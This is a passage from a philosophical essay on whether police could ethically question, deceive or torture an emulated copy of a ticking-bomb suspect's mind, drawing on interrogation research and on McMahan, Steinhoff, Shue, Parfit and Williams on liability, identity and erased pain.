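The best evidence for this approach comes from recordings of real interviews. *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results* (Alison, Alison and colleagues, 2013) analyses 418 videos, totalling 288 hours, of 58 British police interrogators questioning terrorism suspects who were later convicted. When interviewers showed acceptance and empathy and respected suspects' autonomy, the suspects behaved more constructively and so gave more useful information about people, places and times. Even slight hostility or clumsiness reduced how much they gave. A later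 study of 804 tapes of interviews with 75 suspects, summarised in the University of Liverpool's *Compassionate approach to interrogation more effective, study shows*, found that pressure made suspects resist. Alison gives the example of a suspect who is thinking about talking but decides against it when the interviewer says it is in his best interest. A research review for the US government's High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group (HIG) also concluded that non-coercive, rapport-based methods work best.

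The recordings show only correlations. Nobody assigned interviewers to suspects at random, and it is easier to be warm towards a suspect who already wants to talk. The team that developed this method, called ORBIT, also did most of the research on it. Official support has grown quickly. Méndez and Barela report that training in such methods has reached more than 16,000 professionals in Brazil and 5,500 officers in California. These figures show that police forces are willing to use the methods, but not that the methods would find a bomb within hours.

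Hope, Surmon-Böhr and colleagues (2024) report in *Time Sensitive Interviews with Suspects, Witnesses, and Informants* that research on urgent interviews is very limited. In realistic training exercises, some officers shouted and banged on the table, while others tried to be friendly and came across as patronising. Officers trained in ORBIT did better. Hope and colleagues argue that patience may be fastest if pressure would make the suspect stop talking.

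One real example is a seven-minute interview in 2021 with Wayne Couzens, the police officer who had kidnapped and murdered Sarah Everard. She had been missing for six days, and the officers wanted to find her. Couzens first denied knowing her. The interviewer stayed calm and did not judge him, and within minutes he admitted taking her. But he falsely claimed that a gang had threatened his family and forced him to hand her over at a roundabout.

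Hope and colleagues suggest that the officer might have explained more directly why the police suspected Couzens, or responded to his professed concern for his own family instead of returning to the victim's. An interviewer questioning a human suspect has to choose one approach and can't undo the choice, but police questioning a copy could save its state just before that moment and try both. They could also save the copy once it trusted an interviewer, and start every later run from there. Shulman proposes something similar for emulated workers, whose employers would save them at their most productive and start a new copy from that state for each short job.

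Suppose 50 interviewers each hold two two-hour interviews at normal speed, using a fresh copy each time. They would finish 100 interviews in four hours. If each interview has an independent 3 per cent chance of getting the true location, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95 per cent. Assuming independence is too generous, because some suspects would not talk to anyone. If there is a one-in-four chance that this man is one of them, the chance of success falls to about 71 per cent. That is still far better than one interview, and most of the improvement comes from repetition rather than from any special skill.

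Deceiving the copy conflicts with rapport-based interviewing. Under the Méndez Principles, interviewers should find common ground "without false pretences", and honesty is one of the principles of ORBIT. An honest interviewer would have to tell the copy what it is, and the copy might then refuse to cooperate because it expected the questions to go on forever. Telling it that it is free to stay silent would also be misleading if the police planned to reset it whenever it did. A lie that the copy never discovers might not reduce its trust or the information it gives, but the method would no longer be the one that the Méndez Principles recommend. Supporters of that method also regard legal safeguards such as access to a lawyer as integral to effective interviewing, according to the Association for the Prevention of Torture, and a copy does not have that safeguard if its "lawyer" is a detective.

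### Offering a deal

The police could offer the copy a comfortable life, or a shorter sentence for the original. The copy has no more reason to believe this offer than to believe that talking will end its pain. But the police can give part of a reward in advance, such as a pleasant month before they ask for anything. If the copy runs at a thousand times normal speed, that month would take about 45 minutes. The copy might then think better of the police, though it would still have no guarantee about the following month. No deal will work if the copy cares more about the attack than about anything the police can offer.

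A deal with the original may be more promising. He can see a real lawyer and a signed agreement, and the police can truthfully tell him that they are questioning copies of him. If he thinks one of them will eventually talk, his own silence protects very little, and he may take the shorter sentence while it is still available. Hope and colleagues note that the strength of the evidence is one of the most important influences on a suspect's decision to talk. This suspect can judge that strength well because he knows how he would behave in a convincing fake escape.

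### More control, less need for pain

Torture would be less necessary if the suspect's mind could be copied, because the same powers that make it tempting to torture a copy also help police question it without torture. Anyone who can torture a copy for information can also interview it, since both methods need a copy that can hear and answer questions. If the police can reset the copy, they can repeat the interview, and if they control everything it sees, they can stage a false setting.

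Now suppose that the police have very little control over the copy and can run it only once, at normal speed, in a bare simulated room. They can't repeat the interview or stage an escape, but torturing the copy then loses most of its advantages over torturing an ordinary prisoner. The police also can't be sure that the copy has the memory at all.

A defender of torture could reply that the police should use every method at once, since they can run many copies in parallel. Suppose the painless methods together have an 80 per cent chance of finding the bomb, and torture would succeed in a quarter of the cases where they all fail. Adding torture raises the chance to 85 per cent. With 100 people in danger, that is an expected gain of five lives. If torture were the only method and had the same one-in-four chance, the expected gain would be 25 lives. Someone who counts only lives may still think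 five are enough to justify torture. But this is no longer the usual ticking-bomb argument, in which torture is the only way to save anyone.

A trained suspect might also realize that the scene is staged. If the police scan suspects routinely, he can decide before his arrest never to mention the site to anyone and to treat every lucky escape as a fake. His copy will follow the same rule. But the rule is hard to follow, because he would have to keep the secret from real accomplices too, and watch what he does as well as what he says. The police can also reset the copy after each failed scene and stage a better one. Some suspects would presumably hold out anyway. Pain might make some of them talk when deception has failed, but someone who has prepared this carefully for deception has probably prepared for pain too, and the record of torture gives little reason to expect a true answer from him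 in time.

Premise 4 is strongest when the copy does not know where the bomb is, for instance because technicians scanned the suspect before he found out. Only the original can then reveal the location, and the police may conclude that they have to torture him. But a copy still has the suspect's temper and loyalties, so interviewers could instead test thirty ways of opening the conversation on copies and use the best one with him.

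### Whether the painless methods are wrong too

These methods may themselves be seriously wrong. In Bradley and Saad's story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make sure she is safe before it sells her labour, the company puts her in simulated situations without telling her, erases her memory when she makes a choice it dislikes, adjusts her mind and tests her again. One stage lasts about ten million years from her point of view. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs her, relying on ordinary moral judgments about how to treat a person rather than on any particular theory.

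About half of the list would apply to a suspect's copy. The police create it only to use it. They confine it, monitor its thoughts and lie to it, and they may delete it afterwards. They could not justify deleting it as self-defence. Bradley and Saad reject that defence for OpenMind partly because Emma poses no immediate threat and partly because the company chose to create her. The copy poses no immediate threat either, and the police chose to create it. Emma is also innocent, which is part of why confining her wrongs her. A defender of the police might deny that a bomber's copy is innocent, but if it is, the police wrong it by confining it, even if they never hurt it.

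Consent would not help much, because it has to be informed, and a copy cannot agree to a deception without spoiling it. The police also could not easily make up for the lie by giving the copy a long and happy life afterwards. Bradley and Saad borrow the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example that having supported a colleague's pay rise does not make it acceptable to punch her in the nose. Giving one copy a happy life would do even less to compensate another that the police have already deleted.

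The best defence is that deceiving the copy is the lesser evil. Bradley and Saad think people should be sceptical of such claims by default, because history is full of atrocities that one group committed against another for the greater good. But they do not rule the defence out in principle, and the police have a stronger case for it than OpenMind. OpenMind appeals to the benefits of bringing emulations into use sooner and to competition from less ethical companies, though companies that act on this second reason partly create the race. The police are trying to save 100 people who would otherwise die within hours, and they need to keep up the lie for only an afternoon. If that emergency could justify torturing a copy, it could surely justify lying to one, because torture would involve most of the same wrongs, including the confinement and perhaps the deletion, and would add extreme pain.

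What happens to the copy afterwards may matter more than the lie. In "White Christmas", once the police have the confession, an officer sets Joe's copy to experience 1,000 years a minute, or about 1.4 million years a day, and leaves it running over the holiday. The police gain no information from this. Pausing and storing the copy would avoid both that cruelty and immediate deletion, although Bradley and Saad, discussing Emma's backups, ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys them.

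### Mental privacy and freedom of thought

Searching the scan avoids all the wrongs that depend on the copy being conscious, but it still invades the mind of the original suspect, who is certainly conscious. Bradley and Saad compare the constant monitoring of Emma to life under a futuristic totalitarian regime that watches its citizens' thoughts as well as their actions. A suspect whose scan the police can read has also lost the privacy of his thoughts, even if he never notices.

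How serious it is to extract a memory depends partly on which right that violates. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. It therefore allows lawful searches with a good enough reason, and saving 100 people is a very good reason. But the treaty also protects freedom of thought, which states may not suspend even in a public emergency. If extracting a memory violates freedom of thought, the number of people in danger may not matter legally.

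The police may read a suspect's diary with a warrant, but this is a weaker precedent for searching a scan of his brain than it seems, even if one could argue that a bomb's address is just a fact wherever it is found. The suspect chose what to write in his diary and could have burned it, but he had no such control over what his brain stored. The scan would also contain memories of his childhood and marriage, and opinions he has kept to himself. The police could use a program that reports only the address and then destroys the scan, but the program would still have to search through this other material to find it.

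None of this gives the police a reason to prefer torture. A torturer is after the same memory and also overrides the suspect's decision to keep it to himself. If privacy of thought is absolute, both methods are wrong. Someone who would allow torture in an emergency but forbid the search would have to explain why exposing the suspect's other memories is worse than putting him in agony. That might be easier to explain if the police planned to scan everyone in the city to find out who knew about the bomb, since most of those people would have nothing to do with it.

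## Is the copy answerable for what the suspect did?

Premise 5 justifies torture on two grounds, the lives it saves and the suspect's guilt. The appeal to guilt makes the ticking-bomb argument much easier to accept, because most people would rather hurt a bomber than a stranger. But the original planted the bomb, and the police want to hurt a copy that has existed for only a few hours, all of them in custody. Whether the original's guilt counts against the copy depends on how guilt is supposed to justify torture. The question matters only if copies are conscious, because otherwise the police cannot wrong them.

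### Torture as defence of others

Some philosophers defend torture as self-defence or the defence of others. Uwe Steinhoff (2006), in *Torture – The Case for Dirty Harry and against Alan Dershowitz*, borrows an example from Phillip Montague. A doctor who wants a heart patient dead swallows the patient's pacemaker. The only way to get it back in time is a hasty operation that will kill the doctor. One of the two has to die, and it seems fair that it should be the doctor, whose fault this is, even though the doctor is no longer attacking anybody. Steinhoff applies the same reasoning to a terrorist who has hidden a bomb, even one that would kill only one person, and to the kidnapper in the film *Dirty Harry*. A detective tortures the kidnapper by stepping on his wounded leg, to make him reveal where a girl is suffocating.

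McMahan's *Torture in Principle and in Practice* (2008) reaches a similar conclusion through liability. A terrorist who plants a bomb and refuses to say where it is has made it unavoidable that either he or innocent people will suffer, and justice requires that he be the one. Torturing him does not wrong him if it is necessary and proportionate. McMahan distinguishes this liability from desert, which would make the terrorist's suffering good in itself, and denies that anyone can deserve torture.

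If the torture victim is liable, the police have much less to prove. On McMahan's account, they could torture a liable terrorist to spare even one innocent person equivalent torture, so they would not need to show that 100 lives were at stake. Steinhoff adds that they would not need good odds either. He imagines someone under fire whose gun stops the attacker in time only once in a million shots. Every other shot that hits causes the attacker unbearable pain ten seconds later, too late to help the defender. Steinhoff sees no reason why the defender should stop shooting. If he is right, torture's poor record is a much weaker objection when the victim is liable, provided that nothing milder would work.

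McMahan and Steinhoff disagree about the law. McMahan wants an absolute legal ban, with harsh punishment even for interrogators acting on orders, because governments judge their own cases and would stretch any exception. Steinhoff also opposes torture warrants, but he thinks the law could reasonably excuse a torturer in a real emergency. Fried, reviewing Steinhoff's 2013 book *On the Ethics of Torture*, reports that Steinhoff goes further there and would make such torture legal under necessity statutes. Fried objects that the exceptions would not stay rare in wartime, when hundreds of captured officers might know about a coming attack.

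### Hurting someone who cannot fight back

Henry Shue's 1978 article "Torture" explained how torture could be harder to justify than killing in war even if it does less harm. A prisoner under torture can't fight back, as a soldier in combat usually can, and Shue thought that the laws of war rest partly on protecting the defenceless from assault. *In Defense of the Absolute Prohibition of Torture* (Mayerfeld 2008) adds that helplessness makes the terror worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Torture* point out that Shue did not rule out torture in every imaginable emergency.

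Shue was writing about human prisoners, but his objection seems to apply even more strongly to a copy. A human prisoner may escape torture by fainting or dying, but a copy cannot escape even by dying, because its captors can restart it.

Steinhoff replies that an army may shell enemy trenches from beyond the range of the enemy's guns. The soldiers there are defenceless, yet no law of war forbids the attack. But those soldiers still threaten the troops who must advance on them, while a copy threatens nobody. Deleting the copy would not make the bomb any less dangerous. Course notes from Pomona College on Shue's argument put torture victims in an intermediate position, since they are not threats themselves but may be taking part in something threatening. That describes the original suspect well, but it is harder to say what the copy is taking part in.

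Steinhoff thinks the original is still attacking. As Fried describes the book, an action is not complete while the person can still prevent its intended effect, so a bomber who stays silent has not finished his attack. Whitley Kaufman, whom *Torture Can Be Self-Defense* (2008) criticizes, disagrees and calls the captured terrorist a "Culpable Bystander", meaning someone who did wrong earlier but is not doing wrong now. Even if Steinhoff is right about the original, his definition covers the copy only if planting the bomb was the copy's own action, because the definition is about people finishing what they themselves began.

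Shue also asked whether the victim can end the ordeal by complying. A prisoner who is willing to talk can, but an ignorant one has nothing to tell. Shue doubted that a committed enemy has a real way out either, if complying means betraying everything he believes in. McMahan thinks a guilty bomber can't complain about this, because he only has to do what he ought to do anyway. But that reply assumes the torture stops once he complies, which a copy has no good reason to expect.

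A copy cannot reveal information if its emulation lost the memory of it. McMahan discusses a known terrorist who turns out to know nothing about a suspected plot. If the police torture him by mistake, he may have no complaint, because his own conduct gave them good reason to believe that he knew. This reasoning does not apply to the copy, because the technicians caused the mistake. Even a guilty copy could reasonably complain about it.

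### Turning a mind against itself

David Sussman's 2005 article "What's Wrong with Torture?" gives a different reason for thinking torture especially bad. The torturer uses the victim's own pain and fear to make him act against himself, so the victim feels both helpless and complicit. Steinhoff answers that an armed robber does much the same to someone who hands over a wallet in terror. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Sussman describes the extreme case, in which the torturer's will takes over the victim's whole outlook, whereas some victims never give in.

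Sussman's objection is about what torture is like for the victim, so it applies unchanged to a conscious copy, and may even be stronger there. Sussman writes that the torturer makes the victim's body express the torturer's will. A copy's captors already control its surroundings and whatever body it seems to have, so its will is nearly the only thing they don't yet control.

McMahan replies that someone who has freely made it necessary to turn his will against itself may have made himself liable to that. He gives a similar answer to the worry that interrogational torture uses a person as a tool, while killing in self-defence only removes a threat. Harming people to use them may be worse than harming them to remove a threat if they are innocent, he says, but this difference cannot settle the matter if they are guilty. Lang (2017), in *Legitimating Torture?*, gives the difference more weight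 and argues that it partly undermines Steinhoff's comparison of torture with self-defence. If the copy is innocent, McMahan could agree with Lang, because the police start the copy only to use it, and hurting it removes no threat that it poses.

### Who planted the bomb?

On one view, the copy inherits the suspect's guilt. It remembers choosing the site, and it has the loyalties that led him to choose it. It may still be proud of the plan. Unless someone told it otherwise, it would say it had planted the bomb. The officer in "White Christmas" who leaves Joe's copy to suffer over the holiday seems to take this view.

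But memory and character can't be enough to make the copy answerable. Suppose technicians gave an innocent man a perfect false memory of planting a bomb. He might feel terrible, but he would not be liable to anything. A defender of inherited guilt could answer that the copy's memory is different because it comes, through the scan, from a real event.

Suppose that on Monday the suspect chooses a railway station to bomb, the police secretly scan him that night, and he plants the bomb on Tuesday. A copy made from Monday's scan knows the site and is as ruthless as a copy made from a scan on Wednesday, but it has not planted a bomb, and neither had the suspect when he was scanned. If plans and character were enough for guilt, the Monday copy would be liable, and so would a fanatic in another city who thought of the same plan but never acted on it, but most people think liability depends on what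 someone has done.

Another view is that the copy is innocent, because it has never touched a bomb and has been a prisoner all its life. To test this by extending Montague's example, suppose a machine makes an exact duplicate of the doctor, including the pacemaker in his stomach. A surgeon could save the patient by cutting open either man. The duplicate remembers swallowing the pacemaker and still wants the patient dead. Even so, it seems unfair to kill him when the surgeon could instead kill the man who really swallowed it.

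But the copy may also be doing something wrong now. If it knows what is happening, it could save 100 people by naming a street and is choosing not to. It might be answerable for that silence, whoever planted the bomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this. In its account, the leader of the London plot would force the police to choose between two evils even if he took no active part in the bombing. A copy that refuses to talk forces the police into the same choice.

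Another of McMahan's examples suggests that this would not justify much. A poisoner gives someone a slow poison and refuses to hand over the only antidote. If the victim kills him to get it, that seems to be self-defence. Now suppose the antidote belongs to a stranger who had nothing to do with the poisoning but also refuses to give it up. Killing the stranger would not seem to be self-defence, however badly he is behaving. A copy that is answerable only for its silence is in the stranger's position.

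Dershowitz points out that American courts can imprison a witness who has immunity and still refuses to testify. If the copy refuses to talk, confining it for a while might be fair on the same grounds, but extreme pain goes far beyond confinement. The copy may also be less to blame for refusing than it seems, since it has reason to doubt that the bomb is real or that its captors are the police.

This view fits the copy best because it gives weight to the copy's present choice without blaming the copy for something that happened before it existed. But saying that the copy didn't exist then assumes that the copy and the bomber are different people.

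### One bomber, many branches

The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a similar problem in the 1950s, using the example of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English parliament in 1605. A man called Charles wakes up and seems to remember Fawkes's life, and everything he says fits the historical evidence. These apparent memories aren't enough to make him Fawkes, because the same thing could happen to his brother Robert. Charles and Robert can't both be Fawkes, because then they would be the same person, and there is no reason to choose one over the other.

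If a person is a particular living body or brain, the suspect is the man in the cell and the copy is somebody new who has his memories. On this view, the copy did not plant the bomb and is answerable at most for its silence.

John Locke thought that people are accountable for the past actions they are conscious of having done. The copy remembers planting the bomb just as the original does, so on a simple reading of Locke it is equally guilty. But fifty copies would all remember it too, and they can't all be one man. Many later theories based on memory and character therefore say that a person cannot continue along two branches at once, or that only the closest successor counts. The original is still alive in his own body, so he is the closest, and the copies are again new people. The American philosopher David Lewis held instead that when one person seems to become two, there were two all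 along, sharing a single body until the split. On that theory each copy did plant the bomb, even though no one switched the copy on until hours or years later.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), doubted that identity matters as much as people think. He imagined surgeons transplanting half of his brain into each of his two brothers' bodies. Both people wake up with Parfit's memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, Parfit would have survived in that brother's body, and it would be strange if he died because the other transplant worked too. Yet he cannot be both people. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection, through things such as memories and lasting intentions, which someone can have to more than one later person.

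If a bomber divided in this way and guilt required identity, neither of the resulting men would be guilty, and the bomber could escape all blame by dividing. That is hard to believe, so perhaps guilt can pass to somebody who is not the same person. A copy would then seem to be guilty too, because just after the scan it is about as closely connected to the bomber as the man in the cell is.

Parfit is more cautious about desert. He thought it defensible both to claim and to deny that, if identity consists only of physical and psychological connections, nobody deserves punishment for past crimes. If the claim is true, the original suspect does not deserve punishment either. Parfit also suggested that people deserve less punishment as their connections to their earlier selves weaken. His example is a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl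 at twenty. Oddly, his suggestion implies that a copy that lived through fifty years at high speed might lose its guilt in an afternoon and regain it if reset.

Distinguishing liability from desert strengthens the case against torturing the copy. Liability in McMahan's sense is about who should bear a harm that someone has made unavoidable. When Parfit's bomber divides, only his two successors and his victims are left to bear that harm. In the ticking-bomb case, the original bomber is still there, in custody. Even someone who thinks that guilt can pass to copies could hold that he should bear the harm before they do. So if guilt justifies torturing anyone, it most clearly justifies torturing the original, and police who hurt a copy to spare him are moving the harm away from the person most responsible for it.

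Interrogators also cannot find out whether the copy is guilty by investigating the crime further. McMahan thinks the most serious mistake a torturer can make is about whether the prisoner is a terrorist at all. With a human suspect, a video of the crime might settle this. A video of the original planting the bomb does not settle whether his copy is guilty, because it shows only what the original did, which nobody disputes.

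### Making someone in order to hurt them

Unlike an ordinary suspect, the copy is brought into existence by the police, who decide that it will begin life as a captive. Montague's principle depends on whose fault it is that somebody has to suffer. The bomber is to blame for the danger to the 100 people, but the police are responsible for adding the copy to those who might suffer. That gives them a stronger duty to the copy, just as someone who pushes a man into a lake has a stronger duty to pull him out than a passer-by has. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* opens with a similar point from *Frankenstein*, where the creature tells his maker that he is owed justice and affection more than anyone else.

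The police might answer that the copy has no complaint, because otherwise it would never have existed. This could have some force if they gave it a life worth living, but it has none if the copy's whole life as a separate being is a few hours of agony followed by deletion. Making the copy also doesn't give the police a right to torture it, just as having a child doesn't give parents a right to torture the child.

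In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) argues that protecting conscious emulations depends more on designing good institutions than on individual ethics, and prefers several competing institutions to one central authority. A police force that holds the only scan and controls every run is very close to a monopoly. Applied to interrogation, the proposal might mean that an independent body stores the scan, watches each run and can stop it. But a body set up to protect the copy's interests would have little reason to let the torture begin.

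### Comparing the copy with the bomber's child

McMahan asks what would follow if the police could break a terrorist's will sooner by torturing his small child in front of him. The child has done nothing to become liable, so the father's guilt does not help to justify torturing the child. According to Fried, Steinhoff rejects torturing the child because there is no evidence that it would work better than torturing the terrorist himself. Fried calls this a cop-out and asks about a terrorist who cannot feel pain but loves his child.

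The copy in the test case is less innocent than the child, because it knows where the bomb is and could say so. A closer comparison is the bomber's adult brother, who knew about the plot and approved of it but took no part. Steinhoff might judge him harshly. In another of his examples, he thinks a woman hunted by an armed mob may kill all of them with a grenade, including the unarmed ones who only shout or sneer. But those people chose to join the mob, and the brother had years in which he could have changed his mind or gone to the police. The copy had no such chance, because it first woke up in custody with its loyalties already formed.

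Some copies would be just as innocent as the child. Suppose the only scan was made before the suspect ever thought of a bomb, and the police torture a copy made from it while the original watches. That copy knows nothing about the plot and cannot stop the torture by talking. If it is conscious, a person's moral judgment about torturing the child should apply equally to torturing the copy.

### If only the number of lives is left

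If the copy is not liable, the police have to argue that torturing it is the lesser evil. McMahan describes two versions of that defence. A consequentialist allows torture whenever it prevents even slightly more harm than it causes. Someone who believes in a threshold allows it only when the harm prevented is substantially greater. McMahan admits that "substantially greater" is vague, but his examples of harms large enough to justify torturing an innocent person are the destruction of a city with more than a million children and a year of torture for a billion people. As far as he knows, no actual case of torture has met a threshold that high.

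Only 100 people are in danger in the test case, and if the police also use painless methods, torture might save only about five more lives on average. A consequentialist may think five lives are enough to justify torture, but would then have to accept torturing the bomber's child to save the same five. Someone who believes in a threshold could accept torture for five lives only by setting the threshold far below McMahan's examples.

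Steinhoff's gun example does not apply to an innocent copy, because the defender could ignore the attacker's wasted pain only if the attacker had brought it on himself. An innocent copy has not brought its pain on itself, so the police would have to count all of it, including the pain from every run that produced nothing, unless a reset somehow cancels it.

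## Does erasing the experience undo the wrong?

Suppose the police hurt one conscious copy for an hour and then reset it to its state before the session. The restarted copy has no nightmares about that hour and no fear of the interrogator, because as far as it knows, the questioning hasn't started. A defender of the police might say that the reset cancels the harm. One run is enough to test this claim, because hundreds of runs add up to a greater harm only if each run still counts as a harm after the reset.

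### What a reset removes

Much of the harm of torture comes afterwards. Survivors may live for decades with nightmares, panic, damaged joints and a fear of anyone in uniform. Someone who relives an hour of torture for one hour a week spends 1,560 hours reliving it over thirty years. A reset prevents all of this and repairs any injury to the copy's simulated body.

Doctors use drugs to prevent this kind of aftermath. A few surgical patients wake during an operation but cannot move or speak, because the anaesthetist has given them a drug that blocks their muscles. Some later develop post-traumatic stress disorder. Savulescu, in *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics*, notes that an anaesthetist who realizes what is happening can give midazolam or propofol to keep the patient from remembering it. Kolber (2014), in *The limited right to alter memory*, describes this as a rare chance to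 erase a memory "with limited downside". Offering these drugs for that purpose makes sense only if forgetting helps the patient.

An erased session is less bad than a remembered one, provided the victim still exists afterwards to benefit. Almost anyone facing an hour of torture would rather forget it completely afterwards than remember it for life. This helps the defender of torture with premise 5, because there is less harm to weigh against the lives saved. If nine-tenths of the harm came afterwards, someone who only weighs harms might accept the erased session for a tenth of the benefit. They would still need some benefit, because a tenth of the harm would remain.

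Amon Twyman, in the blog post *Upload Lives Matter… Or Else*, suggests that a total reset negates a copy's torture "to some degree". His example is a captor who isolates a copy for years and resets it whenever it starts to lose its mind. From the copy's point of view, the captor has isolated it only once. Twyman is right that the reset stops the suffering from building up in one mind, but the copy has still spent several years alone.

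### Pain that the victim will forget

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a patient who needs a safe but agonizing operation. He can't have an anaesthetic because the surgeon needs his cooperation, but afterwards a drug removes his memory of the last few hours. He wakes up in hospital and asks whether he has had the operation yet. The nurse knows that he either suffered for ten hours yesterday or will suffer for one hour later today, but she can't remember which of two patients he is. Parfit would prefer to be the patient who suffered for ten hours yesterday, and he thinks most people would too.

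Parfit would rather have had ten hours of pain he has forgotten than have one hour still to come, but this doesn't show that forgotten pain matters less. He has the same preference in a second version of the case, without amnesia. The patient remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either he had five hours of pain and the operation is over, or he had two hours and has another hour to come. Parfit would again choose the longer pain, because it is over. If that were enough to make pain harmless, torture would no longer have harmed anyone once it ended.

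Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to prefer that one's pain be in the past. *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* argues that such preferences are neither rational nor irrational. The police can't rely on this preference in any case, because they have to decide before the session, when all the pain is still in the future.

Parfit also considers what the patient should feel if his operation is later today. Most people in his position would be worried, even knowing that they will forget it. Parfit compares the patient to someone who knows he is about to die and then learns that his death will be painful. That person will never remember the pain, yet he has good reason to care about it. *Old Age and the Preference for the Future* tells a version of the hospital story in which doctors use the amnesia drug to prevent post-traumatic stress. Preventing that stress is a good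 reason to give the drug, but the drug does not make the operation hurt less.

Carbonell (2014), in *Amnesia, Anesthesia, and Warranted Fear*, similarly concludes that patients who expect to forget a painful medical procedure have no less reason to fear it. Carbonell suggests that people who think otherwise may be mistaken about personal identity, about what they are anticipating, or about how to use past experience as evidence. A copy could easily make the last of these mistakes. It remembers no earlier sessions, so it might infer that its captors have never hurt it.

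Some writers think that amnesia can be as good as an anaesthetic, but only in what Parfit calls a "double dose", where the patient has no memories of his life while he suffers and no memory of the suffering later. Parfit considers even this controversial. A double dose would also be useless to the police, because a copy that has no memories during the torture can't tell them where the bomb is.

In *The Self and the Future*, Williams (1970) imagines a captor telling him that he will be tortured tomorrow, but that he will have forgotten the warning by then. The captor adds that Williams will have forgotten his whole life, and then that he will have false memories copied from someone else's brain. Williams thinks that fear would still be the right reaction at every stage. Physical pain, he writes, is "absolutely minimally dependent on character or belief". Some fears do depend on a person's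 state of mind, so someone terrified of heights has less reason to dread a mountain if he will be cured before he gets there.

A reset removes the copy's memories after the pain instead of before it, so the copy goes through the session with its mind intact. If a man would fear tomorrow's torture just as much knowing he would first lose all his memories, it is hard to see why losing an hour of them afterwards would make it less frightening.

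Williams does not think his example settles who will suffer. He also describes the same kind of procedure as an exchange of bodies between two people, one of whom will then receive $100,000 while the other is tortured. In this version, it seems that each should worry about whoever ends up with his memories, even in a different body. Williams finds both versions convincing and admits he does not know which choice would be wise. But the puzzle is about which of the later people he would be, and in both versions the torture is terrible for the person who feels it.

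### Patients who cry out and remember nothing

Drugs already separate pain from memory to some extent. Vogt and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of 26 healthy adults during painful stimulation under midazolam or ketamine. They chose midazolam because it reduces anxiety and stops new memories from forming, and ketamine because it relieves pain. According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2000), doctors originally used sedation during minor surgery only to calm the patient, and used a local anaesthetic to block the pain.

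Some procedures now combine a memory-blocking drug with limited pain relief. Salis and Brenna (2022), in *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics*, give the example of setting a broken bone. The patient is drowsy and may wince or cry out, but can't recall the experience even shortly afterwards. In 2011 a patient wrote to the website AskPhilosophers after a colonoscopy of this kind. An observer could see that the patient was in extreme pain, but the patient remembered none of it. The philosopher Amy Kind (2011) replied that pain someone experienced still counts as pain, even if they don't remember it later.

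According to Salis and Brenna, the anaesthetist Andrew Davidson has argued that this kind of sedation shows doctors acting on the belief that some pain is permissible if the patient won't remember it. He may be right, but the practice is a weak precedent for the police. The pain is usually brief, and the patient has agreed to a procedure meant to help them. Doctors also have a medical reason to limit painkillers, which can slow a patient's breathing or cause dependence. Salis and Brenna know of nowhere that doctors provide amnesia without pain relief, and they think doctors are right not to.

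Their reasons are partly physical. Untreated surgical pain raises blood pressure and stress hormones, slows healing and can lead to chronic pain. The drugs may also prevent conscious memories while leaving implicit ones, which affect how a person behaves without their knowing why, so a patient might forget an operation and still flinch at the smell of the ward.

A complete reset has neither problem, because it restores everything about the copy, including its stress response and any implicit memories. Copies therefore allow a cleaner test than medicine does. If later effects were the only reason to relieve pain, a surgeon would do nothing wrong by cutting open a conscious copy's simulated body without an anaesthetic and then resetting it, a conclusion few people would accept.

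Salis and Brenna define harm as a lasting fall in a person's wellbeing below an acceptable level. This seems to help the police, because an hour of agony that leaves no trace might not qualify. But they also think that doctors have an ethical duty to relieve severe pain when they can expect it. So on their own account, doctors can have a duty to prevent agony that will be erased, even if it is not a harm. The definition also seems too narrow, because it suggests that a man who dies in agony is no worse off than if he had died peacefully at the same moment.

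### Forgetting or dying

A patient who takes midazolam survives with a gap in his memory. It is less clear that a tortured copy survives a reset, because the restarted copy comes from a file that the technicians saved before the session. Nothing in the session has affected it.

One view is that the copy has simply forgotten an hour. It keeps its character and all its other memories. A man who drinks too much and can't remember the evening has not died, and the copy seems to be in much the same position.

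But suppose the technicians load the saved file onto a second computer before they delete the tortured copy from the first. For a few seconds there are two copies, one in pain and begging not to be deleted, and the other just waking up. Deleting the one in pain looks like ending somebody's life. In an ordinary reset, the technicians delete the tortured copy first and then start the other. It would be strange if that small change in timing meant that the tortured copy only lost some memories instead of dying.

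Williams argues that what a person can expect to suffer depends on what happens to him and should not depend on what happens to anyone else. If the same reasoning applies to a copy's survival, starting a second copy can't save the first. The tortured copy's run ends when the technicians delete it, even if they restart the old file a second later.

Someone who agrees with Parfit that psychological connection is what matters could answer that the restarted copy shares nearly all of the tortured copy's memories, intentions and habits, so little is lost, whatever we call the reset. This answer is reasonable if the session lasted an hour, but much less convincing if the copy was running at high speed and experienced ten years since the last save.

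The copy's pain counts whether a reset is forgetting or death. Parfit's dying man has reason to care about pain he will not survive to remember, and so does a copy that will not survive the reset. Erasing the memory helps the tortured copy if the reset is only forgetting, because the copy lives on without the trauma. But if the reset is death, the copy gains only an end to the pain. Killing a prisoner after torturing him also spares him years of nightmares, but nobody thinks better of the torturer for it. The case for erasure is therefore much weaker if the copy does not survive the reset.

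### Deleting one copy when others exist

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explores the possibility that human minds can't be copied exactly, and asks how we should treat emulations, which can be. He proposes that it is wrong to irreversibly destroy knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly one's own, and that the wrong is greater if they are valuable, took a long time to create or are hard to replace. Deleting the last copy of an emulation should therefore count as murder. If other copies exist, the deleted one can be restored, so deleting it is "at worst like property damage". Aaronson thinks a great advantage of this proposal is that nobody has to find out whether emulations are conscious.

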